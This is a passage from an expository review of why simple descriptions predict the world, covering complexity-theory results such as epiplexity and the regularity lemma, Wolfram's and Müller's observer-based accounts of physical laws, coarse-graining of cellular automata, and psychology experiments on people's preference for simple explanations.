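| Toss a coin for each cell | 20 | 2^14 | 10,000 | 10,020 |
| Catalogue of gliders and other objects | 4,000 | 2^25 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Apply the rule step by step | 200 | 2^40 | 0 | 200 |

A reasoner limited to 2^20 steps can use only the coin, and the epiplexity is 20 bits. With 2^30 steps, it can use the catalogue, and the epiplexity rises to 4,000 bits. With 2^40 steps, it can run the rule, and the epiplexity drops to 200 bits. The catalogue takes so many bits because it has to list separately how each kind of object moves and what happens when two of them collide. These facts all follow from the rule, but working them out again for each prediction takes more than 2^30 steps.

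Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this effect. Let Φ be a rule that updates a board of n cells, X a random starting board, and T₁ and T₂ two time limits, where T₁ becomes negligible compared with T₂ as n grows. The system is emergent if, for some number of steps k that may depend on n,

S_T₁(Φ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φ(X) | X) stays within constant bounds, and

S_T₁(Φ^k(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φ^k(X) | X) grows without limit.

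Here S(Y | X) is the length of the best model for predicting Y when X is known. The two reasoners need models of similar length to predict one step ahead. To predict k steps ahead, the weaker one needs a longer model than the stronger one, and the difference keeps increasing as the board grows. Finzi and colleagues expect the Game of Life to meet the definition but have not proved it, and they think a proof would be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the gliders. They report that epiplexity rose and then fell when they trained networks on a simpler cellular automaton, which they take as evidence that such systems exist.

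In chess, a program that follows every line of play to the end is short and plays perfectly, but no computer could finish running it. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, plays at a superhuman level using a neural network with millions of parameters. The network is a long description that replaces a short one requiring too much computation to run.

Predicting data can also take a longer program than producing them. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader trying to predict the name has to reason backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues, who take this example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best time-limited model can be than the program that generated the data. This could hold even if the model may run for longer than that program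 did. A reasoner with unlimited computing time would need only a few more bits than the generating program, because it could always run that program on every possible input and keep the inputs that fit the data.

These cases conflict with a simple version of the reasoner-side account, in which weaker reasoners always use shorter descriptions. Reasoners with less storage do, but reasoners with fewer computing steps don't always. But Finzi and colleagues regard the drop at large budgets as unusual. For most natural data, they expect a reasoner with more computing power to find more structure and use a longer model, which is closer to what the reasoner-side account predicts.

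### A simple stand-in for any function

The pseudorandom generator is an artificial case, designed to hide its structure. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proves a result about every function, however complex and wherever it comes from. Computer scientists call it the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after similar results in graph theory. The best known of those, by Endre Szemerédi, shows that any large network can be divided into a limited number of groups so that the links between most pairs of groups look random.

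Suppose x is a complete record of one day's weather and g(x) is 1 if it rains the next day and 0 if it does not. The function g may be as complicated as the atmosphere. Let F be a family of tests, each a function f of the weather record with values between 0 and 1, such as "the pressure is falling". The lemma states that for any g, any F and any margin ε there is a function h, also with values between 0 and 1, such that

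|E[f(x)g(x)] − E[f(x)h(x)]| ≤ ε for every test f in F,

and h is a combination of a limited number of tests from F. That number depends on ε but not on g or on how many possible weather records there are. One can read h(x) as a probability of rain. If nature replaced the real weather with coin tosses weighted according to h, none of the tests would reveal the change by more than the margin.

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that researchers on algorithmic fairness later arrived at the same condition, which they called "multiaccuracy". The fairness researchers wanted a predictor whose forecasts are right on average for every group on a long list, such as women under 30 or patients with diabetes, even when the groups overlap.

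The proof builds h by repeated correction. The arithmetic is simplest on a scale from −1 for "certainly dry" to 1 for "certainly rain", with h starting at 0 everywhere. If some test f exposes h, so that E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))] > ε, the proof adds ε × f(x) to h(x). If the expectation is below −ε, it subtracts ε × f(x) instead. It then repeats the correction if another test exposes the new h.

Suppose ε is 0.1, the pressure falls on half of all days, and rain follows 80% of those days. On the new scale, g averages 0.6 on those days, so the test "the pressure is falling" gives a difference of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The first correction raises h to 0.1 on those days, which reduces the difference to 0.25. After four corrections, h is 0.4 on those days, which means a 70% chance of rain, and the difference is 0.1, which ε permits.

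The corrections must come to an end because each one reduces the average squared error, E[(g − h)²]. Adding εf changes it by

−2ε E[f(g − h)] + ε² E[f²].

The first term is below −2ε² because h failed the test, and the second is at most ε² because f lies between −1 and 1. Each correction therefore reduces the squared error by at least ε². The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/ε² corrections. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 100 corrections, however complex g is. Trevisan and colleagues add a step that keeps h between −1 and 1, and the same limit holds.

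If the tests are all the circuits with at most s logic gates, h needs a circuit of roughly s/ε² gates, so "simple" here means only somewhat more complex than the tests. Trevisan and colleagues also prove that h cannot in general be simpler than the tests. For any size s, they describe a function that looks random to all circuits of that size but that a slightly larger circuit can compute. That larger circuit can distinguish the function from any stand-in of size s. A more powerful reasoner may therefore need a more complex stand-in for the same function.

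The lemma proves that a suitable h exists, but not that a limited reasoner can find it. Each correction requires finding a test that distinguishes the current h from g. Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning h from examples can be computationally hard even if g is easy to compute.

### Supersimulators

In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) strengthened the lemma so that the stand-in also passes tests far more complex than itself. They prove that for any function g that assigns 0 or 1 to each n-bit input, any power k and any margin ε, there is a size s and a stand-in h of size at most s that passes every test of size up to s^k. The size s may depend on g but always lies between n and a fixed limit. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026), they say that a 2021 paper on algorithmic fairness implicitly contained the result.

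This is consistent with the proof that a stand-in cannot be simpler than the tests. In that proof, the size of the stand-in is fixed first, and the function is then chosen to be just complex enough to defeat it. Dwork and Tankala choose the size after the function. Their construction again works by correction, but each time a test distinguishes h from the function and is added to h, the permitted size of the tests grows too. The squared error still falls by a minimum amount at each correction, so the process ends after a number of rounds that depends only on ε.

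If h had generated the labels, no predictor could beat the rule that guesses 1 whenever h gives 1 a probability above one half. With k = 100 and ε = 1/10, replacing g by h changes the accuracy of this rule, and of any rival with up to about s^100 gates, by at most 10 percentage points. Such a rival can therefore beat the rule by at most 20 points on the real function, g. Every function thus has some level of computing power beyond which even an enormous increase improves predictions only modestly.

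The level may be extremely high, though. In Dwork and Tankala's example for these values, s can be anything up to n^(10^300). A circuit that lists the value of g for all 2^n inputs would be smaller than that unless the inputs were longer than about 10^303 bits. For inputs of any realistic length, the theorem therefore allows a stand-in that is just a complete copy of g. A particular function may have a much smaller stand-in, but finding out requires studying that function.

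### How much a stand-in predicts

The regularity lemma is the best mathematical support so far for the view that simple descriptions reflect the limits of reasoners. Whatever the world is like, a limited reasoner can in principle replace it with a description not much more complex than the reasoner's own tests, and those tests will almost never detect the difference. The existence of a simple description that passes a reasoner's tests is therefore no evidence that the world is simple.

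However, h can pass the tests without predicting g well. Trevisan and colleagues warn that the two need not agree on many inputs. Suppose g's value on each input, 0 or 1, was set once by a fair coin toss or is computed by a pseudorandom rule with a hidden key. The constant h = 1/2 is then a simple description that passes essentially every test a limited reasoner could run, but it gives no information about which inputs g maps to 1. If rain were equally unpredictable but fell on 30% of days, a coin weighted to 30% would also pass.

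A stronger version of the lemma shows that it guarantees no more than weighted coins. Casacuberta and colleagues use a theorem from the fairness literature to describe a simple rule that sorts the inputs into a number of groups proportional to 1/ε. Within each group that is not very small, limited tests cannot distinguish g from a coin with one fixed weight. The stand-in consists of the sorting rule and a list of weights.

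How well the simple description predicts g depends on the weights. If there are two groups of equal size, and g is 1 for 95% of the inputs in one and 5% in the other, a reasoner who guesses the more common value in each group is right 95% of the time. With weights of 55% and 45%, the same reasoner is right 55% of the time. The lemma gives both functions the same guarantee, so it cannot explain why one is so much more predictable than the other. That difference comes from the functions, and if they describe rainfall or the pressure of a gas, it comes from the world. Limits on reasoners therefore cannot explain why the gas laws predict far better than a weighted coin.

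*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) connects these stand-ins with the best predictions a limited reasoner can make. Suppose someone wants to predict Y from X. Among the random variables that efficient tests cannot distinguish from Y, consider the one that is most random given X. Hu and Vadhan show that this variable's probabilities are also the best efficient prediction of Y, under several standard measures of error. The predictor has to be somewhat larger than the tests, as in the original lemma.

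Subtracting the randomness of Y from that of this stand-in gives a gap, which measures how much of Y's apparent randomness comes from the reasoner's limits. The same comparison, applied to whole strings, separates the sources in the earlier table. A million fair coin tosses have a gap of zero, because they are as random for an unlimited reasoner as for anyone else. The generator's output has a gap of nearly 999,744 bits. A bounded reasoner cannot measure this gap by examining the strings, since any efficient method for doing so could also distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. When such a reasoner finds no pattern in some data, it cannot tell from the data alone whether there is no pattern or it lacks the computing power to find one.

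## Physical and simulated systems

Gas molecules, like the output of a pseudorandom generator, follow fixed rules but look random to anyone who cannot do the calculations. But a gas also has a pressure and a temperature, which are easy to predict, and the generator's output has nothing comparable. To find out where such large-scale regularities come from, physicists have studied both real systems and simulated ones that are simple enough to search systematically.

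### Wolfram's observer theory

The physicist Stephen Wolfram explains large-scale laws by combining a property of systems with a limit on observers. Many of his examples are elementary cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each is a row of black and white cells. At every step, each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

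Rule 30 turns a single black cell into a pattern that looks random in many places. Wolfram presumes that the rule is computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find its state after a million steps with much less work than running every step. He expects the same of most systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple, because he thinks that all such systems, including brains, perform equally sophisticated computations. If he is right, a brain cannot predict what a gas will do with much less computation than the gas itself performs.

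Wolfram also argues that every irreducible process has "pockets of reducibility", features that can be predicted with a shortcut. He reasons that if there were none, that fact would itself simplify the process. The argument does not guarantee that any of these features is useful. In *Observer Theory*, he describes an observer as something that treats many states of the world as equivalent, which leaves a description small enough for a finite mind. For example, a piston that measures pressure responds the same way to a huge number of arrangements of molecules. The forces that hold the piston together are much stronger than the impacts of single molecules, so it moves as one object.

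The second law of thermodynamics states that order tends to give way to disorder, which is puzzling because the laws that govern molecules work equally well backwards. Wolfram, in *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, considers molecules that start in an orderly arrangement and collide until they look random. Reversing all their velocities would restore the order. But someone setting up a random-looking arrangement that becomes orderly would have to work out all those collisions, which takes more computation than any human observer can do. Wolfram likens the collisions to encryption that observers cannot undo.

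Wolfram applies the same reasoning to space. In his Physics Project, space is a vast network of points, and rules keep replacing small pieces of the network with other pieces. Observers cannot follow these changes and notice only averages, which he claims obey Einstein's general relativity. This also requires observers to believe they persist through time, although different points make them up at each moment. An alien observer without human limits, or people with future technology, might see things differently.

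### Which parts have proofs

A rule is causally invariant if the order of replacements does not affect which events cause which. *Some Relativistic and Gravitational Properties of the Wolfram Model* (Gorard, 2020) proves that this property is equivalent to a discrete version of general covariance, the principle that physical laws do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The paper also derives a discrete form of Einstein's equations, assuming that the rule preserves the network's number of dimensions in the limit. *Non-Vacuum Solutions, Gravitational Collapse and Discrete Singularity Theorems in Wolfram Model Systems* (2023) gives three conditions under which a rule agrees with Einstein's equations on large scales: causal invariance, a stable number of dimensions, and "weak ergodicity", which roughly means that the network mixes well enough for averages to be meaningful.

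All three conditions concern the rule, and none involves an observer's computing power or belief in its own persistence. Wolfram's claim that general relativity follows from those two features of observers therefore goes beyond the theorems. In the abstract of the version published in *Complex Systems*, Wolfram (2024) only suggests that general relativity, quantum mechanics and the second law can be derived this way. For the second law he has simulations and an informal argument, and he says that explicit proofs will require a precise model of an observer. He also admits that the account appears circular, because an observer persists only if something treats its successive states as the same, and treating states as the same is what observers do.

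*Ruliology* (Rickles, Elshatlawy and Arsiwalla, 2023) defends a philosophical version of the theory, in which laws are whatever stays the same when observers sample the set of all possible computations in different ways. Two of the three authors list Wolfram Research as an affiliation. Outsiders have been more critical. In 2020 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told *Scientific American* that the project was flexible enough to absorb any fact about physics, and the physicist Daniel Harlow saw no sign that it could match the precise predictions of existing theories. Aaronson's objection is serious because the theory starts from all possible computations, so features of the observers must explain everything specific about the laws.

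Shalizi and Moore object that if entropy, the usual measure of disorder, only measured ignorance, an ice cube would melt when someone became sufficiently ignorant of it. Wolfram's explanation of the second law largely avoids this objection because the molecules scramble whether or not anyone is watching. His explanation also relies on observers' limits, which account for why the result looks random to them and why they cannot arrange for the molecules to unscramble.

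### Müller's law without law

The physicist Markus Müller also starts from observers but does not limit their computing power. His *Law without law* (2018) assumes neither an external world nor laws of nature. It represents an observer's state, which includes everything the observer currently perceives and remembers, as a string of bits. Its single postulate is that Solomonoff's method gives the probability of each possible next state, given the earlier ones. The more compressible a next state is, given the earlier ones, the more likely the observer is to experience it.

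Solomonoff's method predicts well in the long run if the world is computable, and Müller reverses this argument. He proves that if his postulate holds, an observer's experiences will very probably come to look as if an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws produced them. Simpler worlds are more likely to emerge. Each observer starts with a private world, but Müller proves that these worlds come to agree under some natural assumptions. For example, if a guinea pig called Abby is almost certain to see another guinea pig, Bambi, watch the sun rise tomorrow, then Bambi is almost certain to experience the sunrise too.

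A more powerful observer might find different laws if Wolfram is right, but not if Müller is, because Müller's probabilities apply to every observer. The weakness of Müller's proposal is that its postulate already favours compressible experiences. The theorems show how simple laws follow from that preference, but not why it should hold. The probabilities also depend on the choice of computer, as Solomonoff's do. Müller presents the theory as a proof of principle, not a theory of everything.

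### Simon's hierarchies

Evidence for the world-side account comes from systems whose own dynamics make some details unimportant. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are hierarchies, in which parts form groups and groups form larger groups. He called such a system nearly decomposable if interactions within groups are much stronger than interactions between them.

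One of his examples is heat in a building. Suppose two offices share a thick wall, and a thin partition divides each office into two cubicles. The cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees in one office and at 20 and 12 in the other. Every hour, the difference between the cubicles in an office halves, while the difference between the two offices' averages shrinks by 1%. After ten hours, the cubicles in the first office differ by 0.02 degrees, but the offices' averages still differ by 3.6 degrees. Two temperatures now describe the building almost as well as four. This would be true even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, because it results from how the walls conduct heat.

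Simon also gave a reason to expect hierarchies. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One has to assemble all the parts in one go, because the unfinished watch falls apart at any interruption. The other builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups, and then the whole watch, so an interruption destroys only the current group. If there is a 1% chance of interruption at each step, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps per watch on average, and the second about 1,200. Evolution and other natural processes should similarly produce complex things faster when stable intermediate forms exist.

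Simon warned that important systems without a hierarchy might largely escape people's notice, because understanding them would take more memory and computation than people have. He declined to say whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it seems hierarchical because they miss the parts that are not.

### Coarse-graining cellular automata

One way to reduce this bias is to choose a class of systems in advance and examine all of them. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, did this with the 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a projection P, which replaces each block with a single cell and discards some detail. They also needed a new rule g for which

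P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)) for every starting row a,

where f^N stands for N steps of the original rule. Running the original rule for N steps and then discarding detail must give exactly the same result as discarding detail first and running the new rule for one step.

Rule 146, whose patterns look random, shows how this works. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule makes a cell black at the next step if the cell and its neighbours now read 001, 100 or 111, and white otherwise. Let each block have three cells, and let P turn a block black only if all three are black.

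Suppose three adjacent cells are black after one step. Their colours depend on five cells in the previous step, v, w, x, y and z, so the triples vwx, wxy and xyz must each be 001, 100 or 111.

- If vwx is 001, then wxy begins with 01, which none of the three combinations does.
- If vwx is 100, then wxy begins with 00 and must be 001. But then xyz begins with 01, which is also impossible.
- If vwx is 111, then wxy and xyz must be 111 too.

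So all five cells were black. By the same reasoning, five adjacent black cells require seven at the step before, and seven require nine. Conversely, nine adjacent black cells always leave at least seven, then five, then three. A block is therefore entirely black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours are entirely black at the start. The new rule g makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This is rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256.

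The result also provides a shortcut. Under either rule, a long run of black cells loses one cell at each end at every step, whatever surrounds it. A run of 301 black cells therefore shrinks to 101 cells after 100 steps. Finding that length by updating the cells one by one takes 20,000 operations, while the shortcut takes one multiplication and one subtraction.

The new rule does not describe smaller patterns. If a coin toss decides the colour of each starting cell, one block in 8 is entirely black at the start, one in 512 after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. The coarse-grained row soon turns almost completely white while the original continues to produce small, irregular patterns, so the prediction remains exact but becomes less and less informative.

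Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes of complexity. They failed with the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white exchanged. They did not know whether these 16 can be coarse-grained at all, but suspected that they had only lacked the computing power to do it.

The figure of 240 includes some very slight simplifications. Rule 110 can carry out any computation and, to their knowledge, was the only elementary rule with a proof of irreducibility. One of its coarse-grainings reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 types. Another relies on the fact that the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. The rule is reducible in this respect, but the resulting prediction, that the sequence will never appear again, is of little use.

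Coarse-graining can be more useful. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* also studies rule 184, a model of traffic in which a car moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Two-cell blocks with no cars, one car or two cars correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and these three states follow their own rule.

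An irreducible system can also have a more informative coarse-graining. In one artificial example, each cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and the letters and digits never affect each other. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits easily. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. *Prediction* (2010) agrees that physics can work despite irreducibility because physicists ask for approximate answers. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that the coarse-graining method does not seem to reveal much about rule 30.

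### Why coarse-grainings are common

Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised to find so many coarse-grainings, because the equation for P imposes far more conditions than there are choices to make. Their explanation starts with the rule for whole blocks. A block of two cells has four possible states, so its rule is a table of 4³ = 64 two-bit entries, or 128 bits. The table for blocks of four cells has 16,384 bits. But the eight bits that define the original rule determine every entry in both tables, so the tables are full of regularities.

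These regularities make coarse-graining much more likely to be possible. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a coarse-graining into two colours. When Israeli and Goldenfeld instead filled in tables for four-colour automata at random, only about one in 16 million had one. They also generated tables with different amounts of structure, and the more compressible tables were more likely to have a coarse-graining. They expect nearly all cellular automata to have one at a large enough scale, based on numerical evidence rather than a proof.

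This evidence favours the view that simple descriptions reflect the structure of the world. If the same short rule applies everywhere in a system, its simplicity carries over to the system's large-scale behaviour, regardless of who observes it. But some of the evidence comes from coarse-grainings as trivial as the missing sequence in rule 110, so it does not show that useful ones are equally common.

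### Parameters that stop mattering

Merging blocks of cells simplifies the states of a system, which *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls state-space compression. In many systems, people can also ignore most of the parameters in the microscopic laws, which the paper calls parameter-space compression.

Diffusion is an example of the second kind. Suppose particles of type A hop one site left or right at each step, with equal probability. Particles of type B stay where they are three-quarters of the time and otherwise hop two sites left or right. One step is enough to tell the types apart, because most B particles have not moved. After 100 steps, about 73% of the particles of either type are within ten sites of where they started. Where the particles are after many steps depends almost entirely on the average and variance of the hops, which are the same for both types.

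Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this effect with the Fisher information matrix,

g_μν = −Σ P(x) ∂² log P(x) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν,

where P(x) is the probability of observing x, the sum covers all possible observations, and the θs are the parameters. The matrix shows how much a small change in the parameters alters the observations. Its large eigenvalues belong to "stiff" combinations of parameters, which strongly affect predictions, and its small eigenvalues to "sloppy" ones, which hardly matter.

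Machta and colleagues' diffusion model has seven parameters, the probabilities that a particle stays put or hops up to three sites in either direction. All seven are equally easy to measure after one step, but after several steps the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The stiffest combination of parameters, the one easiest to measure, controls the creation of particles. The next controls their average drift, and the third their rate of diffusion. Machta and colleagues found a similar hierarchy in models of radioactive decay and of signalling inside cells. Measuring some of the sloppy combinations would take about 10 billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest.

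They also studied a 13-parameter model of a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. As they observed fewer and fewer of its sites, only two combinations of parameters remained important. One measures how far the temperature is from the critical point, and the other the external magnetic field.

These results explain how chemists can predict the spread of a dye in water without knowing the angle between the bonds in a water molecule. They also limit the world-side account, because the hierarchy in diffusion and magnets appears only in coarse observations. An observer who watched individual hops could measure all seven probabilities. The hierarchy therefore depends on what the observer measures, not on how much the observer can compute. Someone who sees only where the particles are after 100 steps needs to track far more particles to recover the lost parameters, and a faster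 computer would not remove that need.

### Whether a powerful observer would keep the simple description

The coarse-graining of rule 146 to rule 128 would predict just as well for an observer that could run the full rule effortlessly, because the equation linking the two rules holds for every starting row and does not depend on the observer. Such an observer would not need the shortcut, however, and could also answer questions about the small patterns that rule 128 leaves out.

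Shalizi and Moore calculate how much of the information in a description of a physical system helps to predict the same variables later. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, stating the internal energy takes about 33 bits, and 87% of that information helps to predict the energy a millisecond later. Stating the exact arrangement of the molecules takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and only half of that information helps to predict the arrangement even a nanosecond later. These percentages depend on the gas and the choice of variables, not on anyone's computing power.

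The choice of variables still depends on the observer. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that many automata have several valid coarse-grainings. They conclude that the system determines which are possible and observers choose among them according to their interests. This supports a version of the joint account in which interests matter even for an observer with unlimited computing power.

### Whether the sample is biased

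The systems people encounter are a biased sample. Wolfram points out that people avoid living where natural forces are unpredictable, build shelters, and fill their surroundings with things they have words for, which makes their environment easier to describe. Scientists also have reason to work on problems they can solve. Machta and colleagues warn that experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time would not show the hierarchy they found. The frequency of simple descriptions in textbooks is therefore weak evidence of their frequency in nature.

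Israeli and Goldenfeld examined all 256 elementary rules, which avoids picking only the successful cases, but they chose this class partly because its rules are simple. The random four-colour automata are not a fair sample of nature either, because almost all of the 3 × 10^38 possible rule tables lack structure, like most of the worlds in the no-free-lunch theorems. The elementary rules are the better comparison if the basic laws of physics are short and the same everywhere, as they appear to be. Even then, many of the systems that nobody has managed to simplify may be like rule 30, and a failed search with limited computing power cannot show whether these systems have a simple description.

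## Experiments on people

Psychologists can vary how much time or information people have and see whether their preference for simple descriptions changes. If the preference comes from people's limits, it should grow when they have less time or more to remember, and shrink when the complex option becomes easier to work out. It should also persist where it lowers their scores, because rewards don't remove those limits. If people prefer simple descriptions only because these are usually right, they should drop the preference once they notice that it lowers their scores.

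### Diagnosing aliens

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to act as doctors on the planet Zorg. An alien called Treda had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome caused both symptoms, Morad's disease caused only the soreness, and a Humel infection caused only the spots. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome as the most satisfying explanation.

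Choosing the single disease over the pair is sensible if all three diseases are equally rare, because few aliens will then have two at once. Lombrozo told 144 other students how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had Tritchet's syndrome, 610 had Morad's disease and 620 had a Humel infection. If the last two occur independently, about 504 aliens have both, which makes the pair ten times as likely as Tritchet's syndrome. Even so, 39% of the students chose Tritchet's syndrome.

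Lombrozo used eight sets of numbers. As a group, the students chose as if they used the numbers correctly but had started out believing that one disease was about four times as likely as two. Half of them would choose two diseases only when the numbers made that explanation about four times as likely as one disease. Each student made only one choice, so this figure may be an average of some students who ignored the numbers and others who followed them exactly.

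The preference also affected what people remembered. Another 108 students saw the test results of 75 aliens for each disease instead of reading the totals. Five of the 75, or 7%, had the disease that causes both symptoms. In the version where two diseases were ten times as likely as one, 41% of students chose the single disease. These students later estimated that 29% of aliens had it, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated 10%. When two diseases were only twice as likely, the estimates were 19% and 8%. The two groups did not differ reliably in their estimates for the other diseases, or in versions where the single disease was a reasonable choice. Lombrozo concludes that committing to an unlikely explanation made students remember its cause as more common than it was.

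In the last experiment, Lombrozo removed the need to calculate by also telling students that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Only 17% then chose the single disease, compared with 61% in the earlier experiment at the same odds of three to two in favour of two diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one lowered the figure only from 61% to 46%, a difference that could be chance. The preference shrank when the complex option became easier to evaluate, as the reasoner-side account predicts. But most students could have done the calculation themselves. In the experiment with 144 students, 69% solved a similar probability problem, and they were hardly more likely than the others to choose two diseases.

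In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that people may prefer simple explanations partly because they consider the causes an explanation includes and ignore those it rules out. Suppose a museum clock runs slow and skips hours. Fault A would cause both problems, while faults B and C would cause one each. If each fault is independently present in 80% of museum clocks, the probability of A without B or C is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%, and the probability of B and C without A is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%, so the complex explanation is four times as likely. Someone who ignores the absent faults compares 80% for A with 64% for B and C, and picks the simple explanation.

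In three studies with 982 participants, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people tended to make this mistake even when the explanations stated which causes were absent. They made it less often when the absences were needed to produce the effects, or when the researchers described the absences as causes of other effects. The shortcut does no harm when causes are rare. If only 20% of clocks have each fault, the single fault is more likely whether or not one counts the absences. People who mostly deal with rare causes could rely on the shortcut for years without noticing a problem.

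People do not always prefer explanations with fewer causes. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (2019), 544 adults compared a simple and a complex explanation. They strongly preferred the simple one when the causes had to explain two independent effects, modestly preferred it when the causes explained a single effect, and preferred the complex one in another arrangement of causes. Brooke-Wilson, Rosenfeld and colleagues show in *Simplicity and Probability in Human Judgment* that ordinary probability theory can account for one form of the preference for simplicity, found in earlier experiments on chains of causes, so some of the preference may not be a bias.

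### Seeds and flower beds

*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* examines kinds of complexity beyond the number of causes. In its first experiment, 202 people recruited online saw ten red dots and two black shapes, such as a point and a line. The researchers described the dots as seeds from a flower and the shapes as flower beds, and asked which bed the flower was in. A computer had randomly picked a bed, then a spot in it, and scattered the seeds around that spot.

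The best strategy is not to choose the bed that contains the best-fitting spot. An ideal guesser averages over every spot where the flower could have been, using

P(X | M) = ∫ P(X | θ) w(θ) dθ,

where X stands for the positions of the seeds, M for a bed, θ for a spot in it, and w(θ) for the probability density of the flower being at that spot before anyone sees the seeds.

Suppose one bed is a single point and the other is a line one centimetre long, and the seeds scatter with a standard deviation of one centimetre in each direction. The average position of the ten seeds is halfway between the point and the middle of the line. The best spot in each bed then fits equally well, but the flower could have been anywhere on the line, and spots near its ends fit worse. Averaged over the whole line, the seeds' positions are only 70% as probable as they are under the point, so the point is the better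 guess. Averaging reduces overfitting, because a bed with many possible spots is more likely to have one that fits the seeds by accident.

The researchers divided the penalty for complexity into four geometric components and tested each with a different pair of shapes and about 50 participants. They then estimated how much weight people gave to each component, where 0 means that people ignored it and 1 means that they used it exactly as an ideal guesser would.

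| Component | What counts against a shape | Weight when asked where the flower was | Weight when asked which shape was closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | It is a line and not a point | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | Its best-fitting spot is at an end, with good spots on only one side | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | It is longer | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | It curves away from the seeds, so the fit worsens quickly around the best spot | 2.21 | 2.27 |

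People penalised all four kinds of complexity, but gave too much weight to dimensionality and robustness and too little to volume. Those whose weights were further from 1 tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.69 for dimensionality and −0.54 for robustness, but only −0.10 for volume.

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 201 new participants had to say which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. The correct answer now depended only on distance, so a preference for simplicity could only lower their scores. Participants still showed the preference, with similar weights for every component except dimensionality, whose weight fell by half but remained well above zero.

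The researchers also trained artificial neural networks, 50 for each version of the task. Networks that learned to find the flower gave the components nearly ideal weights, and networks that learned to find the closest shape gave them almost no weight. This shows that a preference for simplicity is not an unavoidable result of processing such pictures. But the comparison with people was uneven, because the networks learned each task from many examples with the correct answers, while people had only instructions and a little practice. People too might have dropped the preference with enough training.

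The persistence of a preference that hurts performance fits the view that simple descriptions reflect the limits of reasoners. The form of the preference fits that view less well, because averaging over a whole shape seems to take more computation than finding its closest spot. The researchers suggest that people give most weight to the components that are easiest to judge. Anyone can see at a glance whether a shape is a point or a line, while volume in general requires counting all the possibilities that a model allows. A reviewer whose comments *eLife* published with the study raised the same idea and proposed measuring how hard each component is for a network to learn. But the researchers replied that volume in this task is just the logarithm of the line's length. If length is easy to see, the difficulty of computing volume cannot explain why people neglected it.

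Another reviewer questioned whether these weights show that people prefer simpler shapes. The researchers answered that people chose the simpler shape more often when both shapes fitted equally well. The reviewer also objected that four pairs of shapes are too few to support a general conclusion. The researchers replied that the boundary and robustness penalties varied from trial to trial with the position of the dots, but agreed that a wider range of shapes would be useful. The objection therefore applies mainly to dimensionality and volume, one of which has the largest weight in the table.

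### Mazes under time pressure

In *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality*, Rubino, Dayan and Wu (2026) tested the effect of time pressure directly. In their first experiment, 66 people looked for a hidden path through a grid by pressing left, right or up, and lost a life for each wrong move. Every 32-move path consisted of eight four-move blocks, such as left-left-up-up. Each path used only two of six possible blocks, in an order such as ABABABAB, and the participants knew this. In half of the rounds, they had only 20 seconds to finish.

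Rubino and colleagues devised a measure called fragment simplicity to predict people's choices. It counts the stretches of a sequence, of any length, that contain a repetition or a mirror image. After AABAB, for example, adding an A gives a score of 7 and adding a B gives 6, so a person who prefers simplicity should try A. The measure does not require finding the shortest description of the whole sequence.

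People were more accurate on paths whose order of blocks had high fragment simplicity. This measure predicted accuracy better than several other measures, including the length of the shortest expression for the path in a small formal language. When people had to choose between two blocks, they favoured the one that made the sequence simpler. A one-standard-deviation increase in simplicity raised the odds of choosing a block by 67%.

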